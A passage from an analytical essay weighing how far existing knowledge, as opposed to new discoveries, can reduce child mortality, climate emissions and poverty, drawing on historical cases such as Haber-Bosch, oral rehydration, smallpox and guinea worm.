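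0.5 × (1.0 + 0.7) = 0.85 million

deaths a year, about a sixth of the fall. If the newer drugs also get credit for the whole drop in malaria deaths, about 0.4 million, the share rises to about a quarter.

That overstates what the new tools did, because many infants still do not get the vaccines and because bed nets, which were on the 2003 list, prevented many of the malaria deaths. But it may understate the effect of the malaria drugs, since the parasite was becoming resistant to older drugs and deaths might otherwise have risen. Most of the fall in deaths since 2000 probably came from remedies that existed in 2003 and from changes outside medicine.

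Changes outside medicine may account for a large share of the fall in child deaths. Exemplars in Global Health's *Under-five mortality reduction in Senegal* attributes 45 per cent of the fall there to wider use of the measures in the Lives Saved Tool. Its *Under-five mortality reduction in Nepal* puts the figure at 58 per cent. Higher incomes and better-educated mothers could plausibly explain much of the rest.

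Older remedies have had their clearest success against diarrhoea. Black, Fontaine and colleagues report that deaths from it fell by more than 80 per cent between 1980 and 2015, and few poor countries had the rotavirus vaccine until near the end of that period. Differences between regions also suggest that execution matters a great deal. The child death rate fell by 83 per cent in Eastern Asia between 2000 and 2024 and by 53 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, although both could draw on the same medical science. Eastern Asia also grew much richer, which helped it pay for health care.

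However, some of the remedies known in 2003 were recent discoveries. Jones and colleagues described treated bed nets and a vaccine against Hib, another bacterium that causes pneumonia, as new and highly effective. In 2000 the nets reached 2 per cent of the children who needed them, and the vaccine reached 1 per cent. If all medical research had stopped in 1980, the list of remedies to deliver in 2003 would have been much shorter.

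The death rate fell by 3.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015, but by only 1.5 per cent a year afterwards, while the new vaccines were still spreading. Sharrow and colleagues blame the slowdown on too little money, uneven delivery, inequality and weak political commitment, and warn that cuts in foreign aid could make things worse.

The child deaths that remain are also harder to prevent cheaply. Newborns made up 41 per cent of them in 2000 and 47 per cent in 2024. Estimates of the share of premature babies' deaths that existing care could prevent range from 59 per cent, by Jones and colleagues, to 84 per cent in *Born Too Soon*, which assumes that 95 per cent of mothers and babies receive basic care. The South African specialists were much less hopeful about existing remedies for newborns. In Europe 2.5 newborns die per 1,000 births, compared with 26.7 in sub-Saharan Africa, so effective care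 clearly exists. But much of it is hospital care of the kind that Jones and colleagues left out because the poorest countries could not provide it widely.

The 63 per cent therefore should not be applied to today's 4.9 million deaths. As more children get a remedy, fewer deaths remain for it to prevent. A more recent model, in *Expanding the population coverage of evidence–based interventions with community health workers*, estimates that deaths of mothers and young children, together with stillbirths, would have been about 32 per cent lower in 2020 if these workers had brought basic care to 90 per cent of those who needed it. Community health workers usually have only short training. A third is a reasonable guess at what simple care near people's homes could prevent. The 86 per cent calculated from Europe and Northern America is closer to the most that could be prevented with good hospitals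 and a rich country's living standards.

### Illness that no treatment yet stops

Even among small children, preventing some deaths will require new discoveries. Birth defects cause 7 per cent of deaths under five, about 350,000 a year, and Sharrow and colleagues say that reducing them further will require new solutions. Surgeons can already repair many heart defects, so only some of these deaths count as untreatable.

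Among adults, the number of deaths that known treatments could not prevent is much larger. Dementia killed about 1.8 million people in 2021. Cancer killed about 9.7 million in 2022, but cancers differ greatly in how well doctors can prevent or treat them. Cervical cancer kills about 350,000 women a year, and vaccination and screening could prevent most of those deaths. Pancreatic cancer kills about 470,000 people a year, and doctors diagnose about 510,000 new cases, so very few patients survive it. Lung cancer kills about 1.8 million people a year. Most of them would not have developed it if they had never smoked, but patients who already have advanced lung cancer need better drugs.

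Counting deaths gives the same weight to a baby and a 90-year-old. Suppose each child who dies loses 70 years of life and each person who dies of dementia loses 10. Child deaths then add up to 4.9 million × 70 = 343 million years of life lost annually, and dementia deaths to 18 million. If each year lived with dementia also counts as 0.4 of a healthy year lost, the 57 million people who have it lose another 23 million, for a total of 41 million. By this measure, the loss from child deaths is about eight times the loss from dementia, although the ratio depends heavily on the assumed weights and leaves out the burden on families.

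Ageing is harder to count as a cause of death because it rarely appears on a death certificate. More than half of the people who die each year are over 65, and most die of conditions such as heart disease, stroke and cancer, which become far more common with age. If ageing counts as a disease, most of the world's deaths have no adequate remedy, though many of the same deaths have a partial remedy in blood pressure pills and statins if they are attributed to heart disease. Curing one disease of old age also adds fewer years of life than one might expect, because another often follows soon after.

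The relation that Woolf and Johnson used can divide the remaining deaths between poor delivery and the lack of a good enough remedy. If *N* people would die without treatment, *E* is efficacy and *C* is coverage, then

deaths that still occur = *N* × *E* × (1 − *C*) + *N* × (1 − *E*).

The first term is the number of deaths that full delivery would prevent, and the second is the number that need a better remedy. With Woolf and Johnson's drug, at 20 per cent efficacy and 60 per cent coverage, 88,000 people still die. Full delivery would save 8,000 of them, and the other 80,000 need a better drug. So delivery can be the better investment when the available new drugs are only slightly better, even though most of the remaining deaths would take a discovery to prevent. With rehydration salts, by contrast, full delivery would prevent most of the remaining deaths. At the earlier figures of 93 per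 cent efficacy and 40 per cent coverage, about 63 of every 100 expected deaths still occur, and full delivery would prevent 56 of them.

To settle how much of the world's illness and death known treatments could prevent, researchers would have to estimate it for every major cause of death and disability, at every age. They would have to base efficacy on results that some country has achieved in ordinary practice, because treatments often do better in trials. They would have to count healthy years lost as well as deaths, and report ageing separately so that readers could include it or leave it out. They would also need to calculate the total both for full coverage and for the coverage that the best-performing poor countries have reached. Repeating the calculation with only the remedies available in 2003 would show how much the newer vaccines and malaria drugs have added.

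## Whether existing knowledge is enough to stop climate change and end poverty

Climate researchers have had much the same dispute as health researchers, with the two sides set out in a pair of articles in the journal Science. In 2002 the physicist Martin Hoffert and colleagues surveyed the energy sources that might replace coal, oil and gas, found severe shortcomings in all of them, and called for intensive research on new sources. Two years later, in *Stabilization Wedges*, Pacala and Socolow replied that humanity already had the know-how to solve the problem for the next half-century and only needed to scale it up.

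### The wedge calculation

In 2004 the world was emitting 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and on past trends that would double to 14 billion by 2054. Pacala and Socolow estimated that emissions had to stay at about 7 billion for 50 years, and then fall steeply, to keep carbon dioxide in the air below twice its level before industry. On a graph, the gap between the rising line and the flat one is a triangle, with an area of

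½ × 50 × 7 = 175 billion tonnes.

They cut the triangle into seven "wedges". Each wedge is an activity that avoids no emissions at the start and 1 billion tonnes a year by the end, which adds up to

½ × 50 × 1 = 25 billion tonnes.

They described 15 ways to produce a wedge, all of them already in use on an industrial scale somewhere. These are four of them:

| Activity | Needed by 2054 for one wedge | Compared with 2004 |
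|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power instead of coal | 700 gigawatts more | Twice the existing capacity |
| Wind power instead of coal | 2,000 gigawatts more | 50 times the existing capacity |
| Solar power instead of coal | 2,000 gigawatts more | 700 times the existing capacity |
| More efficient cars | 2 billion cars that do 60 miles per gallon, not 30 | Four times as many cars |

Hoffert presented the job as much bigger. *Energy for a Greenhouse Planet*, the summary of a talk, estimates that by mid-century the world could need carbon-free power equal to several times the 10,000 gigawatts it was getting from fossil fuels at the time.

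The two sides were partly counting different things. Pacala and Socolow started from a forecast that already included 50 years of progress. The world economy had been growing by 3 per cent a year and emissions by only 1.5 per cent, because people kept finding ways to use less energy and cleaner fuel. If that progress stopped, the task would take about 18 wedges instead of seven. So their plan relies on continued progress to supply the other 11 wedges, and some of that progress came from inventions.

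Pacala and Socolow also ended their analysis at 2054. Emissions eventually have to fall to about zero, and getting there by 2054 would take 14 wedges, even with the free ones. They accepted that the second half of the century would need revolutionary technology and wanted research on it to begin immediately, but they opposed waiting for it before acting. Socolow (2004), in *Stabilization Wedges*, told a UN climate meeting that a lack of technology was no excuse for inaction.

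Their list also left out cost. Solar panels worked well in 2004, but their electricity cost far more than electricity from coal. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether an unaffordable remedy counts as a known solution.

### Twenty years later

The world passed the solar wedge's 2,000 gigawatts 29 years ahead of schedule, at least in capacity. It had 2,393 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, according to *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

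Emissions rose anyway. The energy sector emitted 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so that is

37 ÷ 3.67 ≈ 10.1 billion tonnes of carbon.

Pacala and Socolow's projection for a world that made no special effort to cut emissions reaches about 9.5 billion tonnes in 2022. Actual emissions that year were slightly higher, mainly because China and other growing economies burned so much more coal. The IEA's *Tracking COP Energy Goals* reports that emissions reached another record in 2025 and that coal power stayed close to its all-time high. Most of the new solar power has met new demand, whereas a wedge requires it to displace coal. Emissions would presumably have been higher without the solar panels, but nobody can measure by how much.

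This record gives some support to both sides. Engineers scaled up solar power, an existing technology, about 800-fold in 21 years, which many people in 2004 would have thought fanciful. But by Pacala and Socolow's own conversion, three gigawatts of solar panels generate only as much electricity as one gigawatt of coal power running nearly all the time. The world's panels therefore replace about 800 gigawatts of coal plants, which burn perhaps 1,600 gigawatts' worth of fuel, far less than the tens of thousands of gigawatts Hoffert was talking about.

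### The share that depends on technology not yet on sale

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a scenario in which the energy sector's net emissions fall to zero in 2050. In the 2021 edition, technologies not yet on the market provided nearly half of the emission cuts in 2050. In the 2023 update, the IEA lowered that share to around 35 per cent, its most recent published estimate. But technologies already on sale in 2023 provide more than 80 per cent of the cuts that the scenario requires by 2030.

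The 35 per cent includes much of heavy industry and long-distance transport, according to the IEA's *Advancing Clean Energy Demonstration Projects*. Clean electricity alone wouldn't eliminate their emissions. More than half of the carbon dioxide from making cement comes from the limestone itself, so a cement works running entirely on solar power would still emit a great deal. Steelmakers use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore as well as for heat. Batteries are too heavy to power long flights.

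But a technology may already have been discovered even if nobody can buy it yet. In 2021 the IEA classed carbon capture at cement works as being at the demonstration stage, hydrogen-based steelmaking as a large prototype, and solid-state batteries as small prototypes. Engineers knew how all three worked in principle, but not whether a full-sized plant would run reliably for years at a price that customers would pay. Finding that out takes some discovery and a lot of building. So although 35 per cent of the cuts fail the strict test for a known solution, the share that needs a scientific breakthrough is probably much smaller.

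The fall from nearly half to 35 per cent in two years came partly from technologies reaching the market, such as sodium-ion batteries. The agency may also have moved its scenario away from technologies that disappointed, so the fall may overstate how much inventors achieved. Hauber (2026) notes that the agency has downgraded carbon capture over several years, to less than 5 per cent of the cuts by 2050, while renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency provide more than 82 per cent. These figures group the cuts by type, not readiness, so they cannot replace the 35 per cent.

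Technologies can also reach the market without being widely adopted. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) tracks 640 energy technologies and finds that about 115 are commercially available but hardly used. Almost 80 of them have been ready for more than five years. Development is moving faster than adoption. About 40 per cent of the technologies still in development have moved up a stage since 2020, compared with 20 per cent of those that were already available then. Adoption is slow for mostly familiar reasons. Electricity regulators avoid new equipment in case it causes a power cut, landlords won't pay for insulation when the tenant gets the lower bill, and polluters have little reason to pay for capturing carbon dioxide.

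For steel, the need for lower costs is hard to separate from the need for invention. The IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* describes the market for near-zero-emission materials as "almost non-existent". It attributes this to a shortage of cheap enough technology, weak policy and customers who won't pay extra. A carbon tax would help with the last two, and a better production process would help with the first. A high enough tax or a large enough improvement in the process might be sufficient on its own.

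How much has to be discovered also depends on the temperature goal and how soon governments act. According to the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, warming passes 1.5 °C by around 2030 in all of the agency's scenarios. In the most ambitious one, it peaks just below 1.7 °C and falls below 1.5 °C by 2100. If governments delay, getting back to 1.5 °C would mean removing nearly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air every year in the second half of the century, using technologies that are unproven at that scale.

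### How solar power became cheap

Scientists at Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned about 6 per cent of the sunlight that hit it into electricity. In the mid-1970s, panels cost around $100 per watt in today's money. By September 2026, a panel cost $0.11 per watt in China and $0.30 in the United States, according to *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026). The cost of installing a large solar plant has fallen by 88 per cent since 2010.

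Solar power became a known solution in 1954 by the loose test, but by the strict test it became one only some time in the 2010s, when countries could afford to run a good part of their grid on it. The progress in between mixed research and execution, and two careful attempts to divide the credit reached different results.

In a 2006 paper, Gregory Nemet studied why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2001. Larger factories accounted for 43 per cent of the fall in cost, more efficient panels for 30 per cent and cheaper silicon for 12 per cent. In a 2018 paper covering 1980 to 2012, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik looked for the causes of such changes. They attributed nearly 60 per cent of the fall in cost to public and private R&D, a little over a fifth to economies of scale and about 7 per cent to learning by doing. After 2001, scale became almost as important as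 R&D.

By these estimates, research accounts for between a third and 60 per cent, and scale for between a fifth and a little under half. The ranges are wide partly because each cause contributed to the other. Kavlak and colleagues found that subsidies and other policies that enlarged the market mattered a great deal, since the sales paid for bigger factories and for companies' own research. A discovery also has to be manufactured before it is useful. Researchers in Australia developed a more efficient cell design in the 1980s, and it took about 30 years to become the industry's standard.

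People sometimes use a simpler rule, that panels get about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles. The rule has forecast prices fairly well, but it can't separate the effects of research from those of mass production. Research results and factory output both grew over the same decades, so either could have caused the fall in prices.

Solar power needed both new research and the execution of known solutions. Panels would probably still be expensive if governments in 1980 had decided that the know-how existed and stopped funding research. But much of the learning took place in factories, which nobody would have built if governments had paid only for research and waited for a perfect cell.

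Cheaper panels now matter less because panels have become a small part of the cost of a solar plant. The cost of solar electricity rose slightly, from $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $44 in 2025 (Casey, 2026, *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*). Grids are a growing obstacle. The IEA says that a new power line can take more than a decade to build, and that permits take up much of that time.

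Higher fossil fuel prices can also speed up the switch to electricity without any new invention. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the energy shock from this year's crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is "turbocharging" that switch.

Companies could do much to settle the climate question by building full-sized plants for clean steel, cement and aviation fuel, running them for several years and publishing what the product cost. If the extra cost were no more than governments already accept for other environmental rules, the remaining problem would be execution. If it stayed several times higher than that after dozens of plants, the optimists of 2004 would have been wrong about those sectors. For electricity, most of the evidence already exists. Where people still build coal plants even though solar and wind power are the cheapest choice, the obstacle is something other than the quality of solar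 cells.

### Technology that arrives late and spreads thinly

About 730 million people still have no electricity, and nearly 2 billion cook with fuels that pollute their homes. The number without electricity has stayed above 700 million since 2021, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, even though solar panels and batteries have spread faster than the IEA's original net-zero scenario assumed. Cheap solar panels alone are evidently not enough to bring electricity to poor households.

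In one sense the solution to poverty is known, because some countries have become rich. In 1960 the average South Korean was about as poor as the average Ghanaian. South Korea has since become rich, and for most of that time it relied on technology invented in other countries. Incomes in Ghana and Malawi could also rise without new inventions.

For a 2010 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn collected two centuries of data on when 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, reached 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. They estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

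A rough calculation shows why delay alone doesn't explain more. Suppose the best technology improves output per person by 2 per cent a year, and a country is always 45 years behind. The leading country is then

1.02⁴⁵ ≈ 2.4

times as rich. That is a big gap, but people in the richest countries earn more than 20 times as much as people in the poorest.

Comin and Martí Mestieri explained much of the rest in a 2018 paper by looking at how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Poor countries now get new inventions much sooner than they used to, but they use them less than rich countries do, and that gap has widened. A country may have had tractors for 80 years and still have very few per farmer. Delays in getting technology explain much of the divergence in incomes in the 19th century, and low use explains much of it in the 20th. In their model, the two together account for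 about 80 per cent of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820.

These results show that poor countries lack technology that exists elsewhere, but not why they lack it or what would change that. They look like strong support for the view that execution is the obstacle, since thin use is much the same thing as low coverage, but a factor can "account for" an outcome without causing it. Farmers may own few tractors because they are poor, and if a government gave them tractors, the machines might be rusting a few years later for lack of fuel, spare parts or large enough fields. Some technology also fits local conditions badly. For example, seed companies breed maize to resist the pests found in Iowa, which are different from those in Malawi.

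### What cash can do and what it can't

The evidence for some remedies for poverty is as good as that for a medicine. In rural Kenya, a charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in villages chosen by lottery. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied 653 villages and reported in a 2022 paper that both recipients and neighbours who had received nothing spent more. Prices barely changed, and each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

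Giving people cash could probably end extreme poverty, in the narrow sense of lifting nearly everyone above the World Bank's line of about $3 a day. Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this would cost around 0.3 per cent of the world's GDP each year, even though governments can't identify the poor perfectly. That is much less than the world spends on its armies. By this definition of ending poverty, the solution is largely known, and Klein and others have a good case when they blame a lack of will.

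However, someone would have to keep funding such grants. In Uganda, Christopher Blattman and colleagues followed young people who had received grants to start a trade. The grants helped people who needed the money. After four years, recipients earned 38 per cent more than similar people without grants, but after nine years the others had caught up.

Sustained growth does. An income of $1,000 that grows by 7 per cent a year for 25 years becomes

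$1,000 × 1.07²⁵ ≈ $5,400.

No trial of a cash transfer, a school programme or a small loan has produced anything close to that. In 2008 a commission of politicians and economists led by the Nobel laureate Michael Spence identified 13 economies that had grown at least that fast for 25 years or more since 1950, including Botswana, China and South Korea. They shared some features, including high investment, stable prices and openness to trade, but the commission admitted that it did not know which conditions were sufficient for growth. In the 1990s many Latin American governments opened their markets, sold state companies and balanced their budgets, much as advisers in Washington recommended, and most of their economies grew less than hoped. China went against much of that advice and grew faster than any of them.

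Economists know a good deal about what ruins an economy, and hyperinflation and civil war reliably do. That knowledge is useful for preventing collapse, but it is less help in making a country that is already poor grow. Even Amodei, who expects so much from AI in medicine, treats very fast growth in poor countries as something to dream of.

### When execution needs a discovery

The usual answer is that poor countries need better institutions, such as honest courts, competent ministries and reliable officials. North and South Korea began with the same language and much the same technology, but different rules made South Korea rich. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how institutions shape prosperity. But knowing that good institutions matter is very different from knowing how to create them. An international monitoring group once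 gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws nearly full marks, even though corruption there was widespread.

Two experiments show how little people know about getting governments to carry out known solutions, even on a small scale. In India, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster worked with a charity that checked whether government nurses came to work, while the local health authority promised to dock the pay of those who didn't. Attendance rose sharply at first, but after 16 months the scheme had no effect because the authority had started to excuse absences. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues tested a scheme to hire extra teachers on short contracts, which had raised test scores in an earlier trial. Scores rose again where a charity ran the scheme, but not where the government ran it.

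The Kenyan schools had a remedy supported by trial evidence, a budget, and a government willing to try it, but nobody knew how to make it work inside that ministry. Learning how would be a discovery in social science. A known solution can therefore still require new discoveries, because carrying it out can depend on knowledge of how to organise, pay, monitor and persuade people, and some of that knowledge doesn't exist yet.

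China has the best example of what such a discovery can be worth. In the late 1970s, collective farms gave villagers little reason to work hard, and the state relied on these farms for cheap grain. Some villages quietly divided the land among households. Each family owed the state a fixed amount of grain and could keep or sell the rest. Justin Yifu Lin estimated that this change explains about half of the 42 per cent rise in crop output between 1978 and 1984. The state still got its grain, so few officials had a reason to block the change. Officials later applied the same idea to industry, where factories sold a quota at the planned price and anything extra at the market price.

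Family farming was an old practice, and the discovery was that the Chinese state could allow it without losing the grain supply or its grip on power. A better-designed rule got around much of the opposition from powerful groups, which the political-will argument treats as a fixed obstacle. Somebody might likewise find a way to close coal plants that their owners and workers would accept, and that could cut emissions more than a better battery would.

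If every failure of government counts as a missing discovery, the claim can't be tested. Sometimes the people in charge know which reform would work and refuse it because they would lose money or office. A reform can also be well known without anyone having designed a version that compensates everyone who could block it. Discoveries about institutions also often don't transfer to other places, as the case of the Kenyan teachers shows. A vaccine that works in Peru will usually work in Nepal, but a way of paying nurses may not work even in the next district.

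They also take a long time to confirm, and greater intelligence does little to speed this up. The Indian scheme looked like a success for months before it collapsed. In an afternoon, an AI system might suggest a thousand ways to run a ministry, but the ministry would have to agree to try any of them, and it could try only a few at once.

Economists could test whether existing knowledge is enough to end poverty through growth. They would write down a set of policies and forecast the results before a group of countries tried them, then compare those countries 15 or 20 years later with similar ones that did something else. If nearly every country that carried out the policies grew, the poverty that remained elsewhere would be a failure of execution. If growth didn't come even where governments carried them out faithfully, the policies would be missing something that nobody has yet found. The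 test would be slow, and the comparison would always be imperfect because governments that agree to reform differ from those that refuse. Provinces or cities, which are far more numerous, could try the policies sooner, and China learned most of what it knows about reform from local trials like these.

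## How often past technologies had to wait for a discovery

Research and mass production both helped to make solar cells cheap. Other technologies had very different histories. Some had to wait for a discovery, and others for people to use what they already knew. Four cases have well-documented dates:

| Problem | Key discovery | First success in practice | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of nitrogen fertiliser | Ammonia made from the nitrogen in air, 1909 | Factory in Germany, 1913 | Use grew quickly only after 1950 |
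| Dehydration from diarrhoea | Glucose carries sodium into the body, about 1960 | Trial in Dhaka, 1968 | Still incomplete |
| Smallpox | Vaccine, 1796 | Within a few years | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Guinea worm | How people catch it, 1870 | National campaigns, 1980s | 10 human cases in 2025 |

### Nitrogen fertiliser

In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades. Crops need nitrogen, but most plants can't use the nitrogen in air until it has combined with other elements. Farmers relied on manure, on crops such as clover, and increasingly on nitrate from mines in Chile. Crookes expected the mines to run out and said chemists would have to learn to get nitrogen from the air instead.

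Chemists already had much of the knowledge they needed. They had known since 1785 that ammonia consists of nitrogen and hydrogen, and by the 1880s they understood how temperature and pressure affect a reaction. They had also known since the 1780s that electric sparks make nitrogen and oxygen combine. In 1905, seven years after the warning, a Norwegian company began using sparks to make fertiliser, but the process took so much electricity that it was profitable only near cheap hydropower.

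Fritz Haber, a German chemist, worked on a cheaper reaction:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

It runs in both directions. At 1,000 °C and normal pressure, ammonia makes up only about 0.005 per cent of the gas. Because four molecules turn into two, high pressure favours ammonia, and while the share is this small it rises in proportion to the pressure. At 200 times normal pressure it is about

200 × 0.005% = 1%.

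Cooling the gas raises the share of ammonia further but slows the reaction, so Haber also needed a good catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. In July 1909 he and his assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, showed the chemical company BASF a small machine that made about 125 millilitres of liquid ammonia an hour.

Carl Bosch, an engineer at BASF, had to make this work in a factory. Haber's catalyst was osmium, one of the rarest metals, and a team under Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests before finding a cheap one based on iron. The first steel reactors burst after about 80 hours because hot hydrogen removed the carbon that made the steel strong. Bosch lined them with soft iron, which contains little carbon, and drilled small holes in the outer shell to let the hydrogen out. The factory opened in 1913.

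The laboratory machine came 11 years after the warning, and the factory four years after that. Those last four years involved more than execution, because nobody had known how to build a reactor that would survive. The fertiliser took much longer to come into wide use. Factories produced less than 5 million tonnes of nitrogen this way in 1950 and more than 80 million in 2000, and roughly half of the world's people now depend on food grown with it. The famine Crookes predicted did not come in the meantime, partly because farmers ploughed new land and the Chilean mines lasted longer than he expected.

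### Oral rehydration

The ingredients of oral rehydration salts are ancient, but doctors had no good reason to think that a cholera patient could absorb them. Doctors knew by the 1830s that cholera kills by dehydration, and in 1832 Thomas Latta, a Scottish doctor, injected salt water into patients' veins. Intravenous drips work well but need sterile fluid and trained staff. Salt water taken by mouth mostly passes straight through the patient.

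To explain experiments on how the gut absorbs sugar, the American biochemist Robert Crane proposed in 1960 that glucose and sodium cross the gut wall together and that water follows them. He wasn't looking for a cholera treatment. When researchers gave cholera patients a mixture of glucose, sodium and water, they learned that the disease leaves this route working.

An early test in the Philippines used too strong a solution, and several patients died. In 1968 David Nalin and Richard Cash, American doctors working in Dhaka, reported that patients who drank as much of the right mixture as they were losing needed 80 per cent less fluid by drip. In 1971 war drove millions of people from what is now Bangladesh into camps in India, where cholera broke out. Dilip Mahalanabis, an Indian doctor, ran out of drips at one camp, so his team mixed the salts in bulk and had relatives give them to patients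 in cups. The death rate fell from about 30 per cent to 3.6 per cent. A before-and-after comparison in an emergency is poor evidence of the exact effect, but it was good evidence that people with no medical training could give the treatment.

Crane's discovery may not have been necessary. In 1953 another Indian doctor, Hemendra Nath Chatterjee, had reported in The Lancet treating 186 cholera patients with a drink containing salt and glucose. He had no comparison group, and few researchers noticed. Knowing how glucose and sodium work together gave later doctors a reason to persist, even after patients died in the Philippines.

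It took 11 years to go from Crane's idea to the camps, and more than 50 years later the drink still doesn't reach everyone who needs it. The best-known success is in Bangladesh, where BRAC, a local charity, began sending workers from house to house in 1980 to teach mothers to mix the drink at home. By 1990 they had taught more than 12 million households. BRAC paid each worker according to how much the mothers remembered when someone checked later, which was itself a useful discovery about execution.

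### Smallpox

Edward Jenner, an English doctor, had less theory to work from than Crane did. He had heard that people who caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not catch smallpox. In 1796 he deliberately infected a boy with cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Scientists did not discover viruses for another century.

The smallpox vaccine reached much of the world within about ten years. A Spanish expedition took it to the Americas by infecting a series of orphan boys with it, one or two at a time, because liquid vaccine spoiled on the voyage. By the early 1950s smallpox had stopped spreading in Europe and North America. But in 1967, 171 years after Jenner's experiment, the world had 10 to 15 million cases a year.

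Several things had changed by then. In the 1950s the British scientist Leslie Collier found a way to mass-produce a freeze-dried vaccine that lasted for months in tropical heat. In the 1960s the American microbiologist Benjamin Rubin invented a two-pronged needle that used about a quarter as much vaccine and that health workers could learn to use in minutes. WHO had adopted the goal of eradication in 1959 at the Soviet Union's suggestion, and in 1967 it gave the programme its own budget.

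The campaigners also changed their strategy. If each patient infects five others in an unprotected population, mass vaccination has to protect more than

1 − 1/5 = 80 per cent

of people to stop the disease, and reaching that share is very hard where records and roads are poor. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine to try. His team looked for outbreaks instead and vaccinated the people around them. Smallpox disappeared from the region while fewer than half of its people had protection. The method worked because the disease spreads fairly slowly and causes an obvious rash, so health workers could find patients in time. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

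The smallpox vaccine of 1796 was enough to eliminate the disease in rich countries. Eradicating it in the tropics also took two modest inventions, a better strategy, and cooperation between governments during the Cold War. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, because they all came within about 15 years. But the campaign did not need a new theory of disease or a new kind of vaccine.

### Guinea worm

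Guinea worm is the best example of a disease people can fight without a drug or vaccine. People swallow the larvae in water that contains tiny infected fleas. A worm up to three feet long grows inside the body and burrows out through the skin, and removing it by winding it around a stick can take weeks, as CBS News reports. Alexei Fedchenko, a Russian naturalist, worked out the role of the fleas in 1870. His discovery was enough to show that people could prevent the disease by straining drinking water through a cloth and keeping anyone with an emerging worm out of ponds.

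Nobody tried this worldwide for more than a century. In 1986 an estimated 3.5 million people in 20 countries had the disease, according to *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Carter Center, a charity, has led the campaign since then. Village volunteers hand out filters, report cases and help people stay out of the water, and health workers treat some ponds with a chemical that kills the fleas. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) gives a provisional count of 10 human cases in 2025, with four in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan.

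Most of that progress came before 2015, when there were 22 cases. The number fell by an average of about 34 per cent a year from 1986 to 2015, but by only about 8 per cent a year over the next ten years. One reason for the slowdown is that people did not know enough about how the worm spread. In 2012 health workers in Chad found that dogs were carrying it too, and researchers came to suspect that dogs, and some people, were catching it from raw or undercooked fish and frogs. Straining water does not prevent infection from food. Chad now pays people to report infected dogs and keep them tied up.

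The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) reports that infections in Chad's dogs have fallen by 92 per cent since 2020. It also calls national political will essential and says it "can't be bought or imported". Governments had to want the campaign, but political will would have achieved less in Chad if nobody had noticed that dogs were infected.

### The war on cancer and the Moon landing

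In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and put men on the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. According to *Cancer Crusade*, Richard Rettig's history of the Act, a small group of influential private citizens pushed the law through against the opposition of the National Institutes of Health and most biomedical scientists, who knew well that turning research into treatment is slow and uncertain.

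When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, engineers had never built a rocket big enough, but they could calculate what they needed. The basic equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, is

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

A rocket must gain roughly 12 kilometres a second to send a spacecraft to the Moon. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, it must start with e³ ≈ 20 times its final mass, so about 95 per cent of its starting mass must be fuel. Apollo still needed many inventions, but its managers could divide the job into parts and check each one against a target, and they landed two men on the Moon in eight years.

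Nobody could write such an equation for cancer in 1971, because scientists did not know what goes wrong in a cancer cell. Many suspected that viruses caused most human cancers. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from normal cells, which turned attention to faults in patients' own genes. Drugs that attack such faults took longer still. Researchers found an abnormal chromosome in one kind of leukaemia in 1960, but imatinib, the drug that blocks its harmful product, did not reach patients until 2001. About nine in ten patients in the main trial were alive after five years.

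The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for an ageing population, was about 8 per cent higher in 1991 than in 1971. It has since fallen by about a third. The new funding sped up progress in treating a few cancers, especially in children, and helped pay for the missing research, but it could not produce a cure by a deadline.

The comparison with Apollo has two weaknesses. Apollo cost about $25 billion, while the National Cancer Institute received between $6 billion and $7 billion from 1972 to 1980, so the cancer effort was not on the same scale. Part of the cancer problem also had a known solution, which was to reduce smoking. Smoking caused about three in ten American cancer deaths, and the Surgeon General had declared it a cause of lung cancer in 1964. A campaign against smoking as determined as the search for a cure would probably have saved far more lives in those 20 years than the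 new drugs did.

### Three attempts to count

Individual cases can support almost any view, so researchers in the 1960s and 1970s tried to count how often new technologies had depended on discoveries. The political argument was much like today's. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said it was time to "zero in on the targets" and fully apply existing medical knowledge. *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (Comroe and Dripps, 1974) reports that people summed up his position as "we know all we need to know".

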